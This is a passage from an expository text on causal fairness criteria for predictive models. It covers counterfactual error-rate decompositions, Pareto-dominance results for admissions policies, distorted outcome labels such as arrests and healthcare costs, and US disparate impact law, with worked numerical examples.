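Let group 0 be white defendants and group 1 black defendants, and consider only people who do not reoffend. Write F(r, c, g) for the share of group g that would get a high-risk prediction if the model received r as their race and the convictions they would have had as members of group c. The actual false positive rates are F(0, 0, 0) and F(1, 1, 1). Zhang and Bareinboim's three counterfactual error rates for a change from group 0 to group 1, measured on people in group 0, are:

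- direct: F(1, 0, 0) − F(0, 0, 0), which changes only the race the model receives;
- indirect: F(0, 1, 0) − F(0, 0, 0), which changes only the convictions;
- spurious: F(0, 0, 1) − F(0, 0, 0), which compares the two groups as if both were white.

Their explanation formula connects these quantities to the total gap:

gap = direct(0 → 1) − indirect(1 → 0) − spurious(1 → 0).

A reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper, whose comments NIPS (2018) published, found the minus signs unintuitive. They appear because the formula measures two of the changes backwards. The same calculation is easier to follow as a walk from one group's rate to the other's:

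F(0, 0, 0) → F(1, 0, 0) → F(1, 1, 0) → F(1, 1, 1).

The first step changes the race the model receives, the second changes the convictions, and the third replaces the white defendants with black defendants. The three resulting changes in the error rate add up to the total gap, whatever the form of the model or the causal equations.

The spurious part can be large even if race and age are unrelated in the population, because both affect reoffending, making it a collider. In the earlier interest-rate example, the whole gap in error rates is spurious in this sense.

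### A zero gap that hides discrimination

The causal parts of an error-rate gap can cancel each other out. Suppose a lender requires at least three years of on-time payments from men but more than five from women. Women have longer payment records, and men who repay would have had the same records as women who repay if they had been women.

| Years of on-time payments | Male repayers | Female repayers |
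|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 to 5 | 20% | 30% |
| Over 5 | 40% | 60% |

The lender approves 60% of male repayers and 60% of female repayers, so it satisfies equal opportunity. If it applied the women's rule to the men, it would approve 40% of them, so the direct part is −20 percentage points. If the men also had the records they would have had as women, the rate would return to 60%, a change of +20 points. The spurious part is zero, so the total is zero. If the same were true of defaulters, the lender would also satisfy equalised odds, even though it openly holds women to a stricter standard.

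The size of each part depends on the order of the steps. If the men's records change first, 90% of them meet the men's rule, and applying the women's rule then lowers the rate to 60%, so the direct part is now −30 points. Zhang and Bareinboim prove four versions of the formula, which use different orders and starting groups. All four give the correct total, but an auditor who reports a single figure for direct discrimination has to state which comparison was used. Here, 30 points is the more relevant figure for women, since 90% of female repayers would get loans under the men's rule.

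Counterfactual fairness allows the same kind of cancellation. The school that computes U = X − 160 + 8A adds eight points for members of group 1, and this direct effect of race offsets the indirect effect through the exam. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, a model trained to limit violations of counterfactual fairness had a direct part of −0.102 and an indirect part of 0.096. Undoing the effect of unequal schooling requires this offset, but people who object to any use of race will reject it.

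### Estimating the parts from data

If the analyst knows the structural equations, the three steps of inferring, changing and recomputing give every part. Otherwise, Zhang and Bareinboim give conditions under which observational data are enough. Let Z be the features that neither the protected attribute nor the outcome affects, and W the model's other features, apart from the attribute itself. The analyst needs a set of recorded variables C that

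- includes Z;
- blocks every non-causal path that connects the attribute or the outcome to W;
- contains no variable that lies on a causal path from the attribute or the outcome to W, or that such a variable affects.

The direct part, for example, is then the sum over all values w and c of

[Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, w, z) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, w, z)] × Pr(w | A = 0, c, y) × Pr(c | A = 0, y).

The difference in brackets comes from running the model, and the other factors come from the data.

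A model that uses prior convictions fails these conditions, because convictions affect reoffending. Learning that a defendant did not reoffend reveals something about the unrecorded causes of their convictions. The analyst would have to know those causes to work out what the defendant's convictions would have been in the other group. The same problem arises in most forecasting, where the useful features influence the outcome.

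The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Only one of the four rates in the walk from group 0 to group 1, F(1, 1, 0), requires convictions that nobody observed. F(1, 0, 0) uses the real convictions of white defendants who did not reoffend, so an auditor who can run the model can compute it by changing the entry for race. The auditor can therefore always measure the direct part in this version of the formula. Subtracting it from the gap gives the sum of the indirect and spurious parts, and only separating those two requires the untestable assumptions.

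### Zhang and Bareinboim's experiments

In a simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim compared three models that used the same features. The first had no fairness constraint, the second was constrained to halve the gap in false positive rates, and the third was constrained to halve each of the gap's three parts.

| Constraint | Accuracy | Total gap | Direct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | −0.476 | 0.381 |
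| Halve the total gap | 90.4% | −0.238 | 0.620 |
| Halve each part | 90.1% | −0.238 | 0.191 |

Halving the total gap made the direct part much larger, because a stronger direct effect offset the other two. This supports their warning that a developer who optimises for equalised odds may increase direct discrimination. The exact figures are uncertain, because the published equations do not seem able to produce them. Under those equations, 82% of people have Y = 0 and the groups are equally large, so a gap of 0.476 alone would make at least 19% of predictions wrong.

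The other experiment used the COMPAS data to train new models that predict reoffending. Without a constraint, a model that used race, demographic variables and prior convictions was 74.6% accurate, with a gap of 7.7 percentage points in false positive rates. Constraining the gap reduced it to 0.5 points and lowered accuracy to 73.7%. Zhang and Bareinboim could not use their formula to estimate the direct part for these models, so they dropped prior convictions. Without convictions, the model trained to limit the gap had a direct part of 1.5 points. A model trained to limit the direct part itself reduced this to 0.1 points and was 72.1% accurate. An auditor interested only in the direct part could have kept the convictions and rerun the original models with race changed.

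The NIPS reviewers also asked why a developer should want all three parts to be small. If an analyst accepts prior convictions as a legitimate reason for a prediction, the indirect part may not need correcting. The formula measures the parts but does not show which are unfair. One reviewer added that the method assumes independent background factors, an assumption that no randomised experiment could test.

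### The Pareto-dominance result

Developers can also turn causal definitions into constraints on decisions. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues examine the consequences in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). They imagine a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants and knows only each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The people who set admissions policy all want more graduates. They may also want more students from an underrepresented group, but they disagree about how much this matters. Formally, the value of admitting an applicant is

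Pr(the applicant graduates if admitted) + λ × (1 if the applicant is in the underrepresented group, otherwise 0),

where each decision maker has their own λ of zero or more. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every one of these decision makers would prefer some other policy that admits no more students than the college has room for.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and found the best admissions policy under each of several causal criteria. One was counterfactual equalised odds, which compares admission rates across racial groups, separately for applicants who would graduate if admitted and for those who would not. Others were counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, a version that forbids the effects of race only along chosen paths. For each criterion, another policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

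Counterfactual fairness had the most drastic effect, because it required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their race or test score. If one applicant has the highest chance of admission, that chance must equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. So if the applicant could have had any test score in the other group, everyone in that group must have the maximum chance. The same argument, starting from that group, shows that everyone in the first group must have it too. If the college also used age, which race does not affect, it could select by age but still not by test score.

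An invented example shows how much a lottery can cost. A college has 250 places and 1,000 applicants:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Chance of graduating if admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 400 | 100 | 90% |
| Less prepared | 200 | 300 | 50% |

A lottery would admit 100 people from group 1 and produce 175 graduates on average. The college could instead admit 120 well-prepared applicants from group 0, all 100 well-prepared applicants from group 1 and 30 others from group 1. It would then have 130 students from group 1 and 213 graduates.

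The lottery result depends on the equations as well as the graph. If belonging to the other group would change every applicant's score by the same amount, as in Fair Add, the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness with two thresholds that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely in practice.

### What "almost always" means

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies satisfying counterfactual equalised odds, counterfactual fairness or path-specific fairness are strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. If there are finitely many combinations of features and outcomes, a distribution is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and the set of all such lists has a volume. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume, just as a line drawn on a square has zero area, so a distribution picked at random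 from any smooth density would have zero probability of being an exception. The proof extends this idea to continuous features and assumes that the value of admitting an applicant varies continuously across applicants, without clusters at single values.

For counterfactual equalised odds, the reason is that there are more constraints than thresholds to adjust. Any policy that is not Pareto dominated has one threshold for each group. With two groups, the number of places and the requirement of equal admission rates among future graduates together fix both thresholds. Admission rates among applicants who would not graduate must also be equal, and with both thresholds already fixed, this can happen only by coincidence. The same argument applies to ordinary equalised odds, so the problem does not come from causal reasoning.

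Such coincidences can still be constructed, as in Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios, where a fixed threshold for each group satisfies equalised odds exactly. The theorem also does not establish how large the loss is. The loss may be tiny for distributions close to an exception, and a college that tolerates small differences between groups may avoid it altogether.

### Is accuracy the right yardstick?

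The result depends on measuring policies by the graduates and the diversity they produce. Kusner and colleagues had already questioned such measures because the outcome may reflect past discrimination. If prejudiced employers make it harder for one group to hold a job, and unemployment leads to default, then even a perfect prediction of default is not counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues argue that the developer should instead predict a version of the outcome with the protected attribute's influence removed. Removing the bias is then expected to lower accuracy on the recorded outcome, so lower accuracy is not evidence against the method. They also regard the conflict between equal opportunity and equal precision as irrelevant, because the corrected outcome is independent of the attribute and so has the same base rate in every group.

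This reply is strong when the outcome is a poor measure of what matters. In Kusner and colleagues' example of crime prediction, neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, and an algorithm that predicts arrests accurately will send still more police there. The reply is weaker for college admissions. A degree can benefit the student who earns it even if unequal schooling affected who was likely to graduate, and the lottery in the example produces fewer graduates overall and fewer from group 1 (60, compared with 105 under the alternative).

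Another reply is that the people who all prefer the alternative policy are decision makers, not applicants. Some applicants who would get a place through the lottery would not get one under the alternative. Someone who believes that each applicant has a right to a decision free of racial influence can keep that belief even if the alternative would better meet the college's goals.

The alternative may also be unavailable. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so an American college could not lawfully adopt the group-specific thresholds that make the alternative better. In the example, no policy that ignores race produces both more graduates and more students from group 1 than the lottery. Choosing at random among the well prepared, for instance, would produce 225 graduates but admit only 50 people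 from group 1.

Nilforoshan and colleagues still suggest using causal reasoning to estimate the effects of each policy, then choosing the policy with the best expected results, with any preference for diversity included among the goals. This requires agreement on the goals, which Kusner and colleagues' objection puts in doubt.

### Causes and group gaps in American law

Some American discrimination law uses counterfactuals. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court applied a "but for" test to employment, asking whether the employer would have made the same decision if the employee's sex had been different. The Court compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, changing sex and holding the attraction fixed. This is closer to testing for a direct effect of sex than to counterfactual fairness, which would also change whatever sex affects. In *McCleskey v. Kemp*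 (1987), a study had found that defendants in Georgia were much more likely to be sentenced to death if the victim was white. The Court upheld McCleskey's sentence because he had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

Disparate impact, the doctrine behind *Griggs*, instead starts from a gap between groups and does not require intent. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* explains that a lender can defend a practice that causes such a gap if the practice serves a legitimate business need and no less discriminatory alternative exists. This defence resembles labelling a variable as resolving. In 2015, however, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs in housing cases to identify the policy that caused the gap. Zhang and Bareinboim cite that ruling in support of their method, but it requires plaintiffs to show that a policy caused the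 gap, not to divide the gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to eliminate its use "to the maximum degree possible" (The Leadership Conference, *Trump's Executive Order*). In September 2025 the EEOC, the federal employment regulator, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, and the Justice Department later removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds (Dorsey, *Disparate Impact Liability*, 2025). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule that ends the use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). Two organisations sued over the Bureau's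 changes in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

The doctrine survives in part. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 (Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*), and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, and some state and city laws recognise them (Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate Impact Liability*). In a 2026 opinion, the Justice Department argued that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional, but accepted that a gap may help identify intentional discrimination (HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026)).

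## When the recorded outcome is itself distorted

Equalised odds compares people with the same recorded outcome. Kusner and colleagues objected that prejudice can affect the outcome itself, as when biased employers cause a borrower to default. The record is still correct in that case, since the borrower did default. But often the record doesn't show what the decision maker wants to know, and a model can then satisfy equalised odds for the recorded outcome while making more mistakes about the actual outcome for one group than another.

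### Stand-in outcomes

Courts want to predict crime but have records only of arrests. Whether the police arrest someone depends on how heavily they patrol the area as well as on what the person did:

crime → arrest ← policing ← A.

Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom commit a crime. In group 0, the police arrest 200 of the offenders. In group 1, which they patrol more heavily, they arrest 300 offenders and, by mistake, 100 innocent people. In both groups, a model gives a high-risk label to 80% of the people arrested and 20% of everyone else. Among arrested people in the same group, offenders and innocent people are equally likely to get the label, and the same is true among people who are not arrested.

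| Share with a high-risk label | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Not arrested | 160 of 800 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Offenders | 200 of 400 (50%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
| Innocent people | 120 of 600 (20%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |

The model satisfies equalised odds for arrests but not for crime. An innocent person in group 1 is one and a half times as likely to be labelled high-risk as an innocent person in group 0, even though both groups commit crimes at the same rate.

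If T and F are the model's true and false positive rates for arrests, and the police arrest a share d of a group's offenders, the share of offenders with a high-risk label is

F + (T − F) × d.

The same formula gives the share of innocent people with the label if d is the share of innocent people whom the police arrest. A model that predicts arrests more accurately has a larger T − F, which widens the gap between the groups. A perfect predictor of arrests would label 50% of offenders in group 0 and 75% in group 1. Hardt and colleagues' argument that accuracy promotes fairness therefore depends on predicting the right outcome.

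The best-documented real case comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. They had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The program is supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicts their medical costs, and it does not use race as an input.

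The scores were well calibrated for costs. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year on average and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to poorer access to care and to the way doctors and Black patients interact. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The proportion of patients above the cutoff who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

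The study tested calibration, but equalised odds has the same weakness. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* that a hospital could enforce equalised odds with costs as the outcome and still select minority patients only when they are sicker than other patients.

Training the model to predict a better outcome removed most of the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients each ranked highest. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white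 patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Recorded chronic conditions are also a stand-in for health, because people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Laboratory results make this less of a worry for the main finding, since Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

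*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a tool called AEquity on the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. With only 1,024 patient records, the tool could identify the outcome that led to the least bias. It can help only when someone has recorded a better outcome, and there may be no such record for crime.

### Selective labels

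A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. Let Z = 1 if a past lender approved an applicant. In the graph

A → Z ← credit score → Y,

the records contain Y only for people with Z = 1.

Suppose two groups each contain 600 applicants who would repay, 400 with high credit scores and 200 with low ones. Past lenders approved everyone with a high score, everyone in group 0 with a low score, and a random quarter of the people in group 1 with a low score. A new model approves all applicants with high scores and no others. It therefore approves two-thirds of the people who would repay in each group, but an auditor who has only the past lenders' records will get a different result.

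| True positive rate | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New model, among past borrowers | 400/600 = 67% | 400/450 = 89% |
| New model, among all applicants | 400/600 = 67% | 400/600 = 67% |
| After adjustment, among past borrowers | 400/600 = 67% | 300/450 = 67% |
| After adjustment, among all applicants | 400/600 = 67% | 300/600 = 50% |

The model seems to favour group 1 because the records omit most of that group's low-scoring repayers, whom the model would refuse. To equalise the measured rates, the lender might refuse a random quarter of the high-scoring applicants in group 1. This would create a gap of 17 percentage points against group 1, which past lenders had treated more harshly.

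Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. If lenders gave one group more "benefit of the doubt", they lent more readily to its lower-scoring members. Past borrowers who repaid then have higher scores than all applicants who would repay, and the difference is larger for the group that got less benefit of the doubt. If this holds across a wide enough range of thresholds, a model with equal true positive rates among past borrowers will have a lower rate for that group among all applicants. In their simulated loan data, that group had the lower rate under every adjusted model with a measured true positive rate between 58% and 95%.

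They also studied the New York police's stop-and-frisk records, which cover only people whom officers stopped. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that if the police applied the model to the city's whole population, it would still target 11% of innocent white people, but 14% of innocent black people, 15% of innocent black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. An adjustment for equalised odds left smaller gaps, with rates of 15% for white people and 22% for white Hispanic people.

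To produce these estimates, Kallus and Zhou corrected for differences in race and police precinct between the people stopped and the city's population. They assumed that within each precinct and race, the model's other inputs had the same distribution in both groups. This is doubtful because those inputs include the officers' reasons for suspicion, which are presumably more common among people whom officers stop. The direction of the gaps is therefore more credible than their size.

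The correction they used, reweighting, counts each person in the records in inverse proportion to their chance of being included. In the loan example, low-scoring applicants in group 1 had a one-in-four chance of approval, so each of the 50 recorded repayers among them counts four times. The new model's measured true positive rate then becomes 400/600, which is correct.

Reweighting requires information about the people whom past lenders refused, such as their applications. It also assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded features and group, approval was unrelated to whether they would repay. This assumption fails if loan officers noticed something at interviews that they did not write down, or if the most reliable applicants took better offers elsewhere. And if past lenders had refused every low-scoring applicant in group 1, there would be no repayment records from such applicants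 to reweight.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Many predictions are made so that someone can prevent the predicted outcome. For example, a doctor treats a patient who is likely to fall ill, and the patient stays well. The correct warning then looks like a false alarm in the record. In the examples that follow, Y = 1 is a bad outcome, such as failing an exam.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, imagine a school that predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Everyone who has a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend:

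sex → tutoring → exam result ← preparation.

Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without a tutor, and the model flags exactly those 80 students. If 20 of the flagged boys get a tutor and pass, 80 boys pass in total, so the measured false positive rate for boys is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The rate for girls is zero, because every flagged girl fails. The model therefore violates equalised odds, even though it made no mistakes about who needed help.

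Counterfactual equalised odds solves this by replacing the recorded outcome with the outcome under a fixed decision, usually to do nothing. Write D = 1 if a person receives the intervention, and Y⁰ for the outcome they would have with D = 0. The criterion is

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y⁰.

The model in the example satisfies it, because it flags every pupil who would fail without a tutor and no pupil who would pass.

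This criterion imagines a different decision, whereas Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness imagines a different race or sex. Coston and colleagues think imagining a different decision is more suitable when the decision is whether to help someone. A girl may be at risk of failing because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Treating her as if she had been a boy could mean refusing her a tutor.

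*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) shows that ordinary equalised odds can harm people an intervention already reaches. In its example, 60% of minority pupils who need a tutor have one, compared with 40% of majority pupils. A model satisfies ordinary equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both groups. If tutoring always works and the model tracks only recorded results, it flags 38% of the minority pupils who need a tutor and 52% of the majority pupils who do. These figures come from the formula in the arrest example, with d now the share of pupils needing a tutor who go on to fail. A school that gave tutors only to flagged pupils would cut the share of minority pupils in need who have one from 60% to 38%.

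### Estimating what would have happened

Nobody observes Y⁰ for people who received the intervention. Both papers estimate it from similar people who did not, which requires three assumptions:

- the recorded outcome of anyone without the intervention is their Y⁰, and one person's intervention does not affect another person's outcome;
- every kind of person has some chance of not receiving the intervention;
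- among people with the same recorded features, who receives the intervention is unrelated to Y⁰.

The analyst fits two models. One predicts the risk μ of a bad outcome without the intervention, using only people who did not receive it. The other predicts the probability π that a person receives the intervention. For each person, the analyst then calculates

φ = μ + (1 − D) × (Y − μ) / (1 − π).

For someone who received the intervention, φ is the predicted risk. For everyone else, φ is the predicted risk plus a scaled-up prediction error. The scaling lets these people also represent similar people who received the intervention. The average of φ estimates the average of Y⁰.

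For example, suppose half of a group of similar pupils have tutors, and half of the whole group would fail without one, but the first model wrongly estimates this risk as 0.3 for each pupil. Pupils with tutors then have φ = 0.3. Pupils without tutors have φ = 1.7 if they fail and −0.3 if they pass, an average of 0.7. The average for all pupils is 0.5, which is the true rate. The correct value of π makes up for the error in μ. A correct μ would likewise make up for an error in π, which is why statisticians call such estimates doubly robust.

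The analyst estimates a group's counterfactual false positive rate by summing 1 − φ over the members the model flags and dividing by the sum over the whole group. Mishler and colleagues put these estimates into Hardt and colleagues' linear program, with a tolerance for each kind of error. Adjustment need not reduce accuracy, because the original model may have been trained to predict Y, which can be a poor proxy for Y⁰.

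Coston and colleagues tested the approach on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The intervention was an investigation of the family, and the outcome was another call about the family within six months. A standard model predicted the recorded outcome, and a counterfactual model predicted the outcome without an investigation. The counterfactual model appeared poorly calibrated by race when judged against the recorded outcomes, because black families were more likely to be investigated and investigations reduced the risk of another call. The doubly robust estimates showed that it was well calibrated.

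The researchers could not observe counterfactual outcomes, so they also compared the models with later decisions by social workers. If staff had investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, the standard model would have missed nearly half of the cases in which social workers later placed a child outside the home, compared with 27% for the counterfactual model. If social workers judge risk reasonably well, this is good evidence that the standard model missed families whom investigations had helped.

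Coston and colleagues also prove that equality on a standard measure implies equality on its counterfactual version only under conditions that are unlikely to hold. In their experiments, existing fairness methods sometimes widened the counterfactual version of the gap they were meant to close.

The assumption about who receives the intervention is the weakest part of the method, because no one can test it with the same data. It is more plausible for the hotline, where the records contain most of what the staff see, than for a judge who meets the defendant in person. When the data and the causal graph do not determine a counterfactual probability, an analyst can still report a range for it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an algorithm for calculating such ranges from categorical data.

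### When a fairness constraint repairs the data

Error-rate criteria can sometimes be useful even when the recorded outcomes are distorted. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that training a model under equal opportunity can correct for some distortions and recover the model that most accurately predicts the true outcomes.

Suppose that a lender's records are accurate for an advantaged group but mislabel half of the repayers in a disadvantaged group as defaulters. In each group, half of the applicants have good features and half have bad ones. In truth, 80% of applicants with good features repay and 20% of those with bad features do, so the best rule is to approve everyone with good features. The advantaged group is three times as large:

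| Applicants with good features | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Truly repay | 2,400 of 3,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Recorded as repaying | 2,400 of 3,000 | 400 of 1,000 |

A model that minimises recorded mistakes will refuse everyone in the disadvantaged group, because most of them appear to default. Equal opportunity prevents this by requiring a model that refuses all repayers in one group to refuse all repayers in the other. Refusing applicants with good features in both groups would avoid 200 recorded mistakes in the disadvantaged group but add 1,800 in the advantaged group, so the model with the fewest recorded mistakes under the constraint is the correct one.

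The correct rule satisfies equal opportunity even on the distorted records. The mislabelling is random, so the people still recorded as repayers are a random sample of the true repayers, and the measured true positive rate is still 80%. But equalised odds would rule out the correct rule, because mislabelled repayers with good features count as defaulters whom the lender approved. This raises the measured false positive rate in the disadvantaged group from 20% to 40%.

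The general theorem also allows the records to omit some members of the disadvantaged group at random, at different rates for repayers and defaulters. It requires that

- the best rule approves the same share of both groups;
- the true outcome differs from that rule's prediction at random, with the same probability η in both groups, so base rates are equal;
- the disadvantaged group is not too large and η is not too high;
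- there is unlimited data.

For instance, the result holds if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3. The records can then omit or mislabel any number of the group's repayers, as long as some remain. If the records omit repayers but mislabel nobody, equalised odds works under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

This result differs from the arrest example because the mislabelling is random. In the arrest example, the model's predictions followed whatever determined arrests, such as the neighbourhood, so arrested offenders were not typical of all offenders. Blum and Stangl's mislabelled repayers have the same mix of features as other repayers in their group. A loan officer who distrusted everyone in the group equally might make such errors, but one who distrusted only people from certain streets would not.

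Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the theorem to any distribution of applicants and any class of models. The extension holds only if the most accurate model is already fair on the true data and satisfies a robustness condition, and if the distortion stays within limits. The fairness condition is a substantial restriction. In the earlier example of good and bad credit risks, the most accurate rule violated equal opportunity, so training under that constraint could not have recovered it.

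Akpinar and colleagues tested the recovery result in simulations. They added known distortions to synthetic training data and compared the resulting models' predictions with the original outcomes. Even simple models needed a large amount of data to recover from missing repayers. With smaller data sets and mild to moderate distortion, the constrained model did no better than an unconstrained one. It also performed poorly under other kinds of distortion. Training with the constraint could not recover the best model when base rates differed or when labelling errors were more common in one group.

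Those tests used equalised odds, which Blum and Stangl had already shown to fail under mislabelling, so the tests do not refute the claim that equal opportunity can correct random labelling errors. The results for small data sets and unequal base rates are more worrying, because the theorem for equal opportunity also assumes unlimited data and equal base rates.

A lender cannot check the assumption of equal base rates from the distorted records alone. In the example, 50% of the advantaged group and 25% of the disadvantaged group are recorded as repaying. The records would be the same if every label were correct and the disadvantaged group repaid half as often. The constraint would still lead the lender to approve the 1,000 applicants with good features in that group, but 600 of them would default.

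## Causal graphs under which the criteria agree

Nobody can observe whether a prediction is counterfactually fair, because that depends on how the same person would have fared in another group. Demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration within groups are easy to measure, but they generally conflict. An analyst who knows why group and outcome are related in the data can use a causal graph to work out which of the three a counterfactually fair prediction will satisfy. People who prefer different criteria may therefore disagree about facts, such as whether the police miss more crime in one group than in another, rather than about what fairness means.

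### Three distortions and their criteria

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, derive this correspondence for data in which group and outcome are related only because of how people measured or collected the data. They divide the features into two parts, here called V and P. The protected attribute A does not affect V. P contains proxies, which A affects but which have no causal connection to the outcome. A counterfactually fair prediction can use only V, so which criterion it satisfies depends on the paths between V, A and the recorded outcome Y.

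Suppose that race affects whether the authorities record and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one:

V → crime → Y ← A → P.

This graph represents measurement error in the outcome. Y is a collider on the only path between V and A, so the path is blocked and a prediction based on V satisfies demographic parity. Conditioning on Y opens the path, so the prediction fails equalised odds. It also fails calibration, because A affects Y directly rather than through V.

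Now suppose that a hospital has data only on patients who had a laboratory test (S = 1). Ill people are more likely to have a test, and so are richer people:

V — Y → S ← A → P.

The plain line means that either variable may affect the other. The graph shows selection on the outcome. S is a collider, and everyone in the data has S = 1, which opens the path between V and A, so demographic parity fails. Holding Y fixed blocks the path again, so the prediction satisfies equalised odds. Calibration fails because the open path between Y and A does not pass through V.

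Finally, suppose that a bank has data only on its own customers, and that people's financial records and their group both affect whether they choose that bank:

Y ← V → S ← A → P.

Under selection on the features, the path between Y and A is open but runs through V. Holding V fixed therefore blocks it, and the prediction satisfies calibration. The path between V and A is also open and does not contain Y, so demographic parity and equalised odds both fail.

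An invented example shows the sizes of the gaps. Each group has 1,000 people, and V is 1 for half of them. In both groups, the true outcome occurs for 80% of people with V = 1 and 20% of people with V = 0. The prediction is Ŷ = V. The data on group 1 are complete. The data on group 0 are incomplete in one of three ways: half of the crimes go unrecorded, half of the healthy people never have a test, or half of the people with poor financial records never become customers.

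| Distortion (group 0 / group 1) | Positive predictions | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded crimes | 50% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 40% / 20% | 40% / 80% |
| Untested healthy people | 60% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 89% / 80% |
| Missing customers with poor records | 67% / 50% | 89% / 80% | 33% / 20% | 80% / 80% |

The same prediction satisfies a different criterion in each row. (The true positive rates match in the crime example only because the records omit crimes and never invent them.)

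Anthis and Veitch's Theorem 2 generalises the three cases. If the graph is faithful, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to

- demographic parity if and only if no open path connects V and A;
- equalised odds if and only if every path between V and A either is open and contains Y, or is blocked by a variable other than Y;
- calibration if and only if every path between Y and A either is open and contains V, or is blocked by a variable other than V.

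### The test on income data

Anthis and Veitch checked the correspondence on the Adult data, census records that researchers use to predict income. They invented a protected attribute and assigned half of the people to each group. For 80% of group 1 they changed the recorded race to "Other", so that the attribute affected a feature. They then made three distorted copies of the data, one for each graph.

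On each copy they trained a model that used the features and the invented attribute. To make it counterfactually fair, they computed each person's prediction twice, once as a member of each group, and averaged the two, weighting each by that group's share of the population. This works if the attribute is linked to the outcome only through the distortion. The model then learns to ignore the proxies when it has the attribute as an input, and averaging removes the attribute's effect on the prediction.

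| Distortion | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the gap that should be zero under the theorem is close to zero, and the other two are at least 19 times as large. But Anthis and Veitch built the graphs into the data, so the experiment cannot show how often real data have such graphs. It also tests only whether a counterfactually fair prediction satisfies the matching criterion, not the converse.

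### Accuracy in an undistorted population

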